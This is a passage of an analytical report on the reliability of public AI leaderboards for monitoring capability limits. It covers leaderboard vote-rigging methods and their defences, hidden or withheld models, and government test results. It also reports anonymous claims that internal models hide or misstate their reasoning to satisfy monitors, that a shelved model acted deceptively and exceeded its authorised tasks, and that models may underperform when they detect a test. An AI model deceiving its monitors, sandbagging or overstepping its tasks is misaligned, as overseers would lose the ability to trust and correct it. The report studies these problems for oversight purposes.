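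Flawed questions can expose contamination. If a fifth of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that reasons correctly should score at most about 80%, apart from a few accidental matches. A model that scores 90% has probably learned the key, and an analyst can confirm this by looking at its answers to the questions known to be flawed.

A change in grading can look like a change in the model. One of the largest grading changes came shortly after the Llama 4 release, when Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", which its software had previously marked as wrong. The index score of Scout, a smaller model than Maverick, rose from 36 to 43, while Maverick gained only one point. An analyst who sees a single model's score jump should therefore read some of its answers before investigating whether the developer caused the change.

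### Votes cast to move a score

Anyone can vote on Arena, but a vote counts only if the voter doesn't know which model wrote which answer. Two studies from January 2025 examined what happens when voters do know. One of them, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues), showed that a voter could recognise the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. In an offline copy of Arena, about a thousand dishonest votes were then enough to change a model's position. Arena has a filter for users who ask a model its identity, but it doesn't catch voters who recognise a model by its writing.

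*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, by Min, Pang and colleagues, simulates rigging with about 1.7 million past votes. Any one model appears in only a small share of battles, but the paper found that votes in battles between other models also affect its rank, because Arena fits all the scores together. Rigging those battles as well is faster than waiting for the model to appear, and a few hundred added votes could raise its rank. Both studies are simulations, and neither found that anyone had rigged votes on the live site.

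Dishonest votes raise a model's score more when it has fewer honest votes. If a model has 10,000 evenly split votes, 300 dishonest wins raise its score by about 10 points. If it has only 1,000, the same 300 raise it by about 80. A model's score is therefore easiest to manipulate when the model is newly listed, which is also when a monitoring body most wants to know how good it is.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast one person could vote, and detection of suspicious users. The researchers proposed adding logins and more checks that visitors are human. By their analysis, these measures make an attack much more expensive, though a state could still easily afford one. Min, Pang and colleagues also tested several defences, including filters for anomalous votes, and concluded that the problem needed continued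 work. Arena later adopted a similar filter, dropping votes from people with abnormal voting patterns.

Dishonest votes can leave a trace in the results of individual pairings. When votes are honest, a model's win rate depends on the strength of its opponent, but a dishonest voter picks the model they are promoting every time. Suppose a tenth of a model's votes are dishonest wins. Against an opponent 100 points stronger, its win rate rises from 36% to 42%, which makes it look about 47 points better than it is. Against an opponent 100 points weaker, its win rate rises from 64% to 68%, which makes it look only 28 points better. Unusually good results against the strongest opponents are therefore suspicious. This check needs thousands of votes for each model and would miss dishonest votes in battles between other models. Only Arena can see who cast each vote, so a treaty body that relied on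 Arena would need an auditor with access to the voting records, or at least regular summaries of how many votes Arena had removed and for which models.

### One name, several services

A score can change because the service behind a model's name has changed, even if nobody has tried to influence the ranking. The best example from 2026 is Claude Fable 5. In July, Arena dropped the model's earlier votes from four rankings and counted only those from 1 July onwards. Its changelog entry of 12 July gives no reason, but the cutoff date suggests that the service changed around then.

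Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model returned with a new classifier, a smaller automated system that looks for requests about attacking software. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. The underlying model had not fundamentally changed, according to Lacsina's *Claude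 Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed*.

Votes from before and after the suspension thus rate two different services, and Arena most likely discarded the older ones for that reason. The classifier had a large effect in some fields. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the returned model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, Mercor's own software engineering test, about 10 points less than in June, while its results on professional office tasks hardly changed. An analyst who saw only the coding scores might have concluded that Anthropic's frontier capabilities had declined in three weeks.

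Even the June version's score depended on how testers counted refusals. Vals AI, a company that tests models, let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused, and the combination scored 93.18% on the science test GPQA Diamond. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56%, and the model fell from 2nd to 94th place, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. More than a third of the correct answers credited to Fable 5 had therefore come from Opus 4.8. The overall Vals index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an average can hide such a change.

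Despite Arena's reset, votes since 1 July again mix at least two configurations, because Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards on 7 August. The change cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Arena's entry of 12 July also omits the text ranking, whose score may still include votes from June. The remedy is to record the model's name along with the access point, the date, the reasoning setting, and which model answers when another refuses.

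### Reading the warning signs together

No single sign is proof, and several signs may share a cause. Long, well-formatted answers can produce both a high Arena rank that other tests don't support and a steep drop under style correction, so an analyst should not count the two as independent evidence. A failed identity test or an answer that matches an error in the answer key is much stronger evidence because it has few innocent explanations.

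| Warning sign | What it may indicate | Innocent explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena rank far above results on held-out tests | Tuned model, or training on Arena data | The model is simply better at conversation | Test the public version on fresh conversations from another source |
| Score falls well below its launch value after release | The released model differs from the tested one | Luck in early votes, or a new mix of prompts | Compute a score from votes cast after release only |
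| Announcement credits the score to an "experimental" or "chat" version | Tuned model | A preview of a version the developer later releases | Ask which version the public can use, and compare answers |
| Answers on Arena differ from those of the public access point | Tuned model or special system prompt | Hosting errors, compression or different settings | Ask for the settings and repeat the comparison |
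| Large drop under style correction | Answers written to please voters | Good answers are often longer and clearer | Read a sample of battles |
| High score on a public test, lower on a new test of equal difficulty | Training on the public questions | The new test is harder than its makers thought | Check whether other developers' models fall as much |
| Answers match known errors in the answer key | Training on the answers | A common mistake that many sources repeat | Ask the same questions in a different form |
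| Unusually good results against the strongest opponents | Dishonest votes | Real strength on prompts that suit the model | Ask Arena for an audit of the votes |
| Score jumps in one field while the name stays the same | New safeguards, access point or grader | The developer has improved the model under the old name | Compare the dates with the developer's and the ranking's change records |

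## Allowing for models that are hidden or shown at less than full strength

Developers who shaped their scores in 2025 did so to attract customers. Some picked the most popular of many private variants to rank higher on Arena, and Meta advertised a version tuned for Arena's voters. A party evading a limit on capabilities, by contrast, gains if its best model looks ordinary or appears on no ranking at all.

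The corrections for private testing and tuning all lower a score, so applying them to a developer that is trying to look weak moves the estimate further from the truth. Looking weak is also much easier than looking strong. A developer can lower its score by releasing a smaller model or offering the public only a low reasoning setting, but raising it takes model variants, training data or dishonest votes.

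### Who gains from a wrong score

| Party | What it wants others to believe | Likely error in the ranking | How the error could arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company seeking customers | Its model is among the best | Score too high | Private variants, a tuned model, training on the test questions |
| Company near a limit | Its best model is still below the limit | Score too low, or no score | A weaker public version, or a postponed release |
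| State programme | It does not exist, or is far behind | No score | The model never leaves government computers |
| State that wants to look ahead | Its developers have caught up or lead | Score too high | A national company tunes its model for the ranking with state support |

A company that sells its models and is approaching a limit has the first two motives. It may do best to release models that score a little below the limit, and if several developers did this, their scores would bunch there. Developers who honestly stopped at the limit would produce the same pattern, so bunching cannot be used to tell concealment from compliance.

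OpenAI was in a similar position in August 2026. It slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI told Axios this, which is mildly encouraging, but it had written the threshold itself and was already rewriting the framework. It might be less open if disclosing the same thing would require a treaty body to act.

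### How a capability goes missing from a ranking

Arena lists only models that are "generally available to the global public", according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The April 2026 version of the policy did not include the word "global". Under the newer wording, a model that a company offers only in its home country, or only to its government, does not qualify. Artificial Analysis has a similar gap because it tests models through APIs.

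Some models never reach the public. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described an internal "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest available model, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. The improvement over Mythos 5 was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year, so a ranking without Model 2 probably understated Anthropic's capabilities only slightly. But outsiders know about the model only because Anthropic chose to describe it.

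OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it on 28 September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. OpenAI's list of releases shows that the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. OpenAI then presented a new flagship in November in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A ranking would therefore show no new OpenAI flagship between early September and mid-November, and readers might wrongly conclude that progress at OpenAI had paused.

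Other models reach only selected users. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to a small set of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. Willison quotes the claim that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, without selling the model. Such announcements are also advertisements, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won't Be Released* repeats a colleague's remark that talking up a model's dangers is a classic way for AI companies to show how capable it is.

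OpenAI's claims for GPT-6 Cyber have some outside support. OpenAI released the model on 5 November to a small group of vetted customers and rated it "Critical" in cybersecurity. The company's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, classified them as high severity and has begun releasing fixes, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

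A developer can also release a model with some of its abilities blocked. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos* on mythos.one, a personal website, Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to one of Anthropic's Opus models, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes those safeguards for vetted organisations.

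In the next version, little of this difference appears in general tests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science. For the cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reports only the Mythos results, such as 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, because Fable's safeguards intervene there. Fable's place on a general ranking is therefore a good guide to the shared model's ability in science, but a monitoring body can learn almost nothing from it about the model's ability to attack software. If an agreement covers cyberattacks, the body needs the Mythos results, which public rankings that depend on general access cannot supply.

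Finally, access can end after a release. In June 2026, American export controls took Fable 5 offline three days after its launch, and Mythos 5 also became unavailable. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Arena's policy is to remove a new model if its API does not stay open for at least 30 days. A developer or government that cut off access in the first month could therefore get the model removed from the ranking while continuing to use it.

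### How far rankings lagged behind in 2026

Public records give a date for the first evidence of three of these capabilities. The release date can be used as the date of the first ranking because scores tend to follow within days, though this makes each delay slightly too short. The last column converts each delay into points on the Epoch index, assuming an illustrative pace of 15 points a year.

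| Capability | First public evidence | General release | Delay | Progress in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, Anthropic's announcement | 9 June, as Claude Fable 5 | 63 days | 2.6 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August, ten results in mathematics | From 3 September | 33 days | 1.4 points |
| OpenAI's internal model | 8 September, a proof about fluid motion | None by 24 November | At least 77 days | At least 3.2 points |

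Anthropic developed the Fable models to release Mythos-level capabilities more widely, so Fable 5 is a reasonable end point for the first delay, but only for general ability. In November, more than seven months after the announcement, Anthropic still reserved the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for vetted organisations. Counting from the leaks about Mythos in late March would add a week or two to the delay.

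On 1 August, OpenAI said that an unreleased version of Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing open problems in mathematics. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its new 'Astra' AI model made breakthroughs* (2026) reports that the tokens needed for these results would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of an earlier OpenAI model. Monitoring electricity use or chip deliveries would not reveal work on that scale.

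The public learned of OpenAI's more powerful internal model a month later. On 8 September the company published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August, according to N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?*. Its agents found the proof on 5 September after about 88 hours, according to OpenAI, as quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), so they were already at work when Astra reached its first customers on 3 September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the internal model as more powerful than Astra, so any ranking that listed Astra as the most capable model that month was out of date from the start.

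A computer has checked the proof step by step in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, which is strong evidence that it is correct. The check does not show how much of the proof the model found unaided. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the problem for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, and they had used Claude and OpenAI's Codex extensively. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions and says he got no answer. OpenAI says its agents and researchers did not have access to the pair's work before it was published, but N+ reports that the company did not rule out that anonymised usage data had helped improve its models. The proof is therefore good evidence of a strong internal model, but weaker evidence of exactly how far ahead that model was.

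The internal model was still unreleased on 24 November, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The unreleased systems are separate from the GPT-6.2 models that OpenAI released the week before (Exame, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Her sources are anonymous and many have strong views on safety, which may affect how they describe the gap. The published mathematics at least confirms that the unreleased models exist and are unusually capable.

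The three delays understate how far rankings lag behind actual capabilities. Each is measured from when a developer disclosed an ability, which is later than when the model first had it. The sample also omits models that developers never mentioned. The conversion into Epoch points assumes ordinary progress, whereas OpenAI described its internal model as a "step change in performance".

A delay of two or three months can be serious because a model may do harm before any ranking lists it. According to Mills, unreleased models carried out the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

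### Scores below a model's ability

A model that is tested openly can still score below its ability, either because testers fail to elicit it or because the model performs differently when it detects a test. Evaluators do not claim they can rule this out. In its August report, Anthropic wrote that it was "less confident" in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The problem there is mainly that the tests have become too easy, which is not evidence that Model 2 held back.

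More worryingly, researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it to satisfy human monitors. One expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick their testers. These reports are anonymous and include no rates or test conditions, so an analyst cannot use them to correct a score. They do suggest caution about any claim that a low score proves low ability. Anthropic's staff can inspect a model's internals and still express doubt, while Arena and Artificial Analysis see only its answers.

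### Does competition force developers to show their best?

Someone who trusts rankings could reply that commercial rivalry pushes developers to reveal what inspectors would otherwise have to find out. Economists call a well-known version of this argument unravelling. Suppose models vary evenly in quality from 0 to 100, developers can publish a credible score for free, and buyers cannot otherwise judge a model. If nobody publishes, buyers assume an average quality of 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Buyers then assume that the remaining developers average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until every developer except the worst has a reason to publish.

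For AI developers, the argument holds only if revenue depends on a reputation for capability, users can switch to a rival, and a developer loses something by hiding a good model.

All three hold reasonably well for companies that sell to the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes two weeks in which both companies published warnings about AI, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public. Rivalry also led OpenAI to publish its Navier–Stokes proof. It started work on the proof after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium problems, and published a week later.

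But rivalry only led OpenAI to publish the proof, and outsiders still could not use the model. A published theorem can earn as much reputation as first place on Arena while exposing less of the model. The OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May was also unreleased. According to OpenAI's announcement, it was a general-purpose reasoning model, so its absence from the rankings hid more than the absence of a specialised mathematical tool would have.

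Users can switch only to models that are on the market, so a company has to match only its rivals' best public models. If it has a better one, it can wait to release it until they catch up. When two or three developers lead and all of them hold back their best models, none loses customers by doing so. An effective AI agreement would further weaken the pressure to release better models by slowing the rival releases that create it.

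A company may also lose little money by hiding a model. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 for coding and generating data, which can improve the products the company sells. Mills reports a proposal to keep frontier models inside the companies and give outsiders access through products for fields such as science and mathematics. The companies could then earn money from their best models without offering them for general testing.

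Disclosure also has drawbacks that the simple argument leaves out. In the unravelling argument, the weakest developers stay silent, so buyers can read silence as weakness. In 2026, companies held back some of their strongest models because releasing them risked misuse or failed an internal safety standard. A binding limit would give developers another reason to stay silent, but only about strong models. Once both weak and strong developers have reasons to stay silent, observers can no longer tell them apart by their silence.

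The argument fails for a state programme, because a ministry pays for the work from its budget, has no users to lose, and may value secrecy more than prestige. A state that works through a commercial developer is a mixed case. The company still wants customers, but the government may be able to prevent a release, as the June export controls showed. A limit tied to a ranking will miss a breach if the party keeps the model off the ranking.

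### What the highest public score establishes

Once an analyst has removed the inflation, the highest score is a lower bound on the frontier for the abilities that the ranking tests, because some developers may do better in private. For leading American companies, the cases of 2026 suggest adding at least one to three months of progress to the public figure. Analysts cannot calculate such an allowance for a state programme, because there is no listing date to measure from.

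Comparing countries is even harder, because the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a bound. 80,000 Hours put China's best models about six and a half months behind American ones on public tests. If American companies held their best models back for three months and Chinese companies released theirs immediately, the true gap would be about nine and a half months. A secret Chinese programme could make the gap much smaller.

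A state's absence from the top of a ranking is very weak evidence that it has a secret frontier programme. Suppose a treaty body puts the chance of such a programme at 5%, then finds that the state has no model near the top. This would almost certainly be the case if the programme existed, but it would also be the case perhaps 95% of the time if it did not, because few states have leading developers. The finding therefore raises the chance only to about 5.2%.

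A developer's disappearance from the rankings is more informative if it had been releasing a new flagship every few months. If a long silence is three times as likely from a developer that is hiding a model as from one that is not, the chance that the developer is hiding one rises from 5% to about 14%, which is enough to justify asking for an explanation. But the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra left a similar gap for reasons unrelated to any agreement, so a factor of three may be too high.

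## Checking the rankings against other evidence

An analyst can check a public score when someone else has measured the same model by another method. A handful of such measurements have appeared since early 2025, mostly of Chinese models, and they support the rankings on some points and contradict them on others.

### DeepSeek's third place in January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. By 23 January it was third on Arena's overall ranking. That date was recorded because it settled a forecasting question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (2024), which asked whether a Chinese model would reach Arena's top three. The wider public noticed on 27 January, when American technology shares fell sharply. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes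 technology gap with US* (2026) describes DeepSeek as the first Chinese developer to upend global stock markets in this way.

Someone following Arena had four days' notice, because on 23 January they could have inferred that a Chinese developer had a model whose answers users liked about as much as those of the best American models. Arena scores also measured the change. Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, which uses data from Stanford's AI Index, reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 103 Arena points in January 2024 and by 23 in February 2025, so the American model's expected win rate against the Chinese one fell from 64% to 53%. Because R1's parameters were public, an analyst could also have run the model independently to rule out that its ranking came from a version tuned for voters.

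The ranking did not show what R1 had cost to train, and it showed little about whether R1 could carry out long tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later found that R1 solved 16.7% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 25.4% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, released about half a year after R1, solved 49.5% and 42.6%, respectively.

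Arena's signal came quickly but gave no advance warning. The 88 forecasters who answered RAND's question had Arena's whole history to go on, and their final estimate was 30%, though one surprise doesn't prove that estimate wrong. There is also a selection problem, since people remember the DeepSeek case because it turned out to be real. Ten weeks later, Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick entered the same ranking in second place, which was largely a false alarm. Two cases are far too few to estimate how much a sudden entry into the top three should change anyone's mind.

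### Scores that rise without more compute

Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released a few months earlier, although GPT-5 scores higher on tests. A monitoring body that looked only at training compute would have rated GPT-4.5 as the more worrying of the two.

An even more surprising mismatch between size and score appeared in August 2026, when Qwen 3.8 27B, an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. Willison pointed out that this was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which has 1.7 trillion.

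Parameter counts exaggerate the difference in compute, because many large models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time, so it needs about as much compute per token as a 27-billion-parameter model that uses all of them. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. If Alibaba trained Qwen 3.8 27B on 30 trillion tokens, which is only a guess, training took about 6 × 27 billion × 30 trillion, or 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is under the limit of 10²⁵ that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose but well over the limit of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose. Ten thousand H100s could do it in under three weeks. The estimate leaves out later reinforcement learning and any compute that a larger model used to produce training examples.

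Qwen's score may reflect real abilities that a small model gained from better data and methods, or from training on a stronger model's outputs. In that case, the index picked up progress that a compute count would miss. Alibaba may instead have fitted the model to the tests, deliberately or by training on text that contained them. This explanation deserves some weight because public tests made up 80% of the index at the time.

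CAISI's evaluation of an earlier DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, shows one way to separate the two readings and how easily that method can mislead. CAISI ran the public benchmark SWE-Bench Verified alongside PortBench, its own unpublished test, in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held out) | Drop in points |
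|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 |

GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model with a similar overall score to DeepSeek's in CAISI's tests, drops just as far as DeepSeek does, so DeepSeek's 30-point drop alone doesn't prove fitting. Either both companies fitted their models to SWE-Bench, or PortBench is a harder test that separates strong models from middling ones more sharply. I think the second explanation more likely accounts for most of the drop, but four models are too few to settle it.

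Qwen 3.8 27B is best compared with a model from another developer that has the same public score. GPT-5.6 Luna also scored 52 in August, and it lost 14 points when Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3, which has more held-out tests. If Qwen lost far more than that, fitting would become the better explanation, unless the loss came only from long tool-using tasks, which small models may be worse at. Scores on newly written questions of the same kind would help to rule that out. Factual recall is less useful because a small model has less room to store facts, even if its developer trained it honestly.

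### How far the rankings agree with one another

IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese technology site, reproduces Arena's text and agent rankings for 16 to 22 November 2026. Seven models appear in both rankings at the same reasoning setting. The table adds GPT-6 Astra, which was outside the top ten for text, and the version 5 Artificial Analysis scores for four of the eight models. The scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and the other two come from Google DeepMind's comparison table.

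| Model | Arena text score | Agent Arena net improvement | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1,527 | 16.1% | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon (high) | 1,513 | 18.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 1,506 | 13.9% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1,503 | 27.4% | 65 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1,503 | 13.2% | 49 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (high) | 1,490 | 13.6% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (max) | 1,482 | 3.9% | 47 |
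| GPT-6 Astra (max) | outside top ten | 14.6% | 57 |

The rank correlation between the text and agent columns is 0.63 for the seven models with both scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With so few models, a value below about 0.79 could easily be chance. The correlation rises to 0.89 without Fable 5.2 and falls to 0.41 without Kimi K3.1 Pro. The agent ranking and the Artificial Analysis index put their four shared models in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

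The rankings differ most on Fable 5.2. It is 16 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index and has twice the net improvement on Agent Arena, yet the two models have the same Arena text score. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, has that score too. Someone who watched only Arena's text ranking would conclude that Anthropic's models had not improved in nine months. The most likely reason is that only a small share of Arena's prompts are expert-level. For an agreement about advanced capabilities, the text ranking was a poor gauge of progress among the top models by November 2026.

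A rougher comparison from the summer of 2025 gives a higher correlation. Artificial Analysis scored xAI's Grok 4 at 73, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 70, DeepSeek's R1-0528 at 68 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 64. Cherry AI's *モデルランキング* (2025), an automated copy of Arena's table from 11 August, lists Google's best entry at 1,470, xAI's at 1,434, OpenAI's at 1,429 and DeepSeek's at 1,427, with no Anthropic model in the top eleven. The rank correlation across these five developers is 0.82. With so few developers, only a perfect match would be statistically significant at the usual threshold. A company's best entry on Arena also may not be the model that Artificial Analysis tested.

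Both rankings put DeepSeek ahead of Anthropic that summer. But in CAISI's tests, Anthropic's Opus 4 solved 66.7% of SWE-Bench Verified, while DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 44.6%. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known software flaws, Opus 4 scored 66.7% and R1-0528 scored 36.0%. R1-0528 was ahead in mathematics and on graduate-level science questions. Two rankings can therefore agree because both give too little weight to the same abilities, so a monitoring body should not treat their agreement as confirmation.

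Votes on another platform can differ even more sharply from test results. In a March 2026 copy of Scale AI's ranking from users' votes, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort was 24th, one place above the downloadable Llama 4 Maverick. The chat version of GPT-5 was eighth. CAISI had found GPT-5 first or within four points of first on all eight of its tests.

Converting gaps on different scales into months makes them easier to compare. In September 2026, Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons and put the best open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, close to Epoch's estimate of four months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model was then three points behind the leader. By late November, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind. New tests on the index and stronger American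 models both contributed to the change, but it isn't possible to tell from the scores alone how much each contributed. Mozilla advocates open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy.

"Months behind" can mean two things. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two differ when the leader and follower progress at different speeds. In Mozilla's fit, the time horizons of closed models double every 5.5 months and those of open models every 3.9. If closed models were where open models are now 4.4 months ago, open models are 4.4/5.5, or 0.8 doublings, behind, and would need 0.8 × 3.9, or about 3.1 months, to reach the level of today's closed models. A state that wants to know how long it has to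 prepare needs the second figure, the catch-up time.

### What government testers found

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have tested several leading Chinese open-weight models. Both can run the downloaded parameters on their own servers and use tests that developers have never seen, so their results avoid several weaknesses of public rankings. The table compares these results with rankings or the developers' own test results from about the same time.

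| Model | Public picture | Government result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, mid-2025 | DeepSeek 2 Arena points behind OpenAI's best entry | 35.5% on Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Ahead of GPT-5 on Moonshot's own reasoning and search tests | Below GPT-5 and the older Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks overall |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 2 months behind on DeepSeek's own tests | About 8 months behind overall |
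| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | About 6 months behind overall, 4 on cyber |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Third on the Artificial Analysis index | 32% on ExploitBench, against 76% for leading US models |

In all five cases, the public evidence was more favorable than the government result. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, is the most instructive case because three kinds of evidence exist for it. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and the public Terminal-Bench results roughly agreed. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. If CAISI's ranges are standard errors, as they are in its charts, the 19-point gap is about three times its standard error. Overall, CAISI estimates that GLM-5.2 is level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

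For DeepSeek V4 Pro, much of the difference between the two-month and eight-month figures comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond and three mathematics tests, all four models CAISI compared scored between 87% and 100%, so those tests could hardly show a gap. CAISI committed to its own set of tests before seeing the results, which is good protection against picking tests to suit a conclusion.

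In early August, Kimi K3 was 24 points behind the leader on Arena's text ranking, according to IT之家, a gap small enough that the leader would win only 53% of battles between them. Kimi K3 was further behind on cyber tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious level of attack, in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leaders, although it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

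Yet K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests, and CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 about as capable at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was released in February. If K3's advantage over GLM-5.2 holds more widely, K3 was at most about five months behind the frontier in July. The gap in points was so large because the frontier had just advanced sharply. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gains from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April as among the largest UK AISI had seen. It estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

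The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 does well on general rankings but badly on hacking because Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers. Those answers would contain little about cyberattacks because Anthropic's classifiers block such requests. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable in this way. The theory fits K3 but not GLM-5.2, which CAISI found to be less far behind on cyber than overall. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi thinks that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice and guesses that it is about six months behind in general.

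The government results also have weaknesses. The agencies switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so their comparisons include capabilities that the public cannot use and the rankings therefore do not measure. CAISI's estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench. UK AISI says that it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it did not try to draw out their full ability, and its simulated networks have no defenders. All five cases are open-weight models, and they come from only three companies. They do not include Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena in early August.

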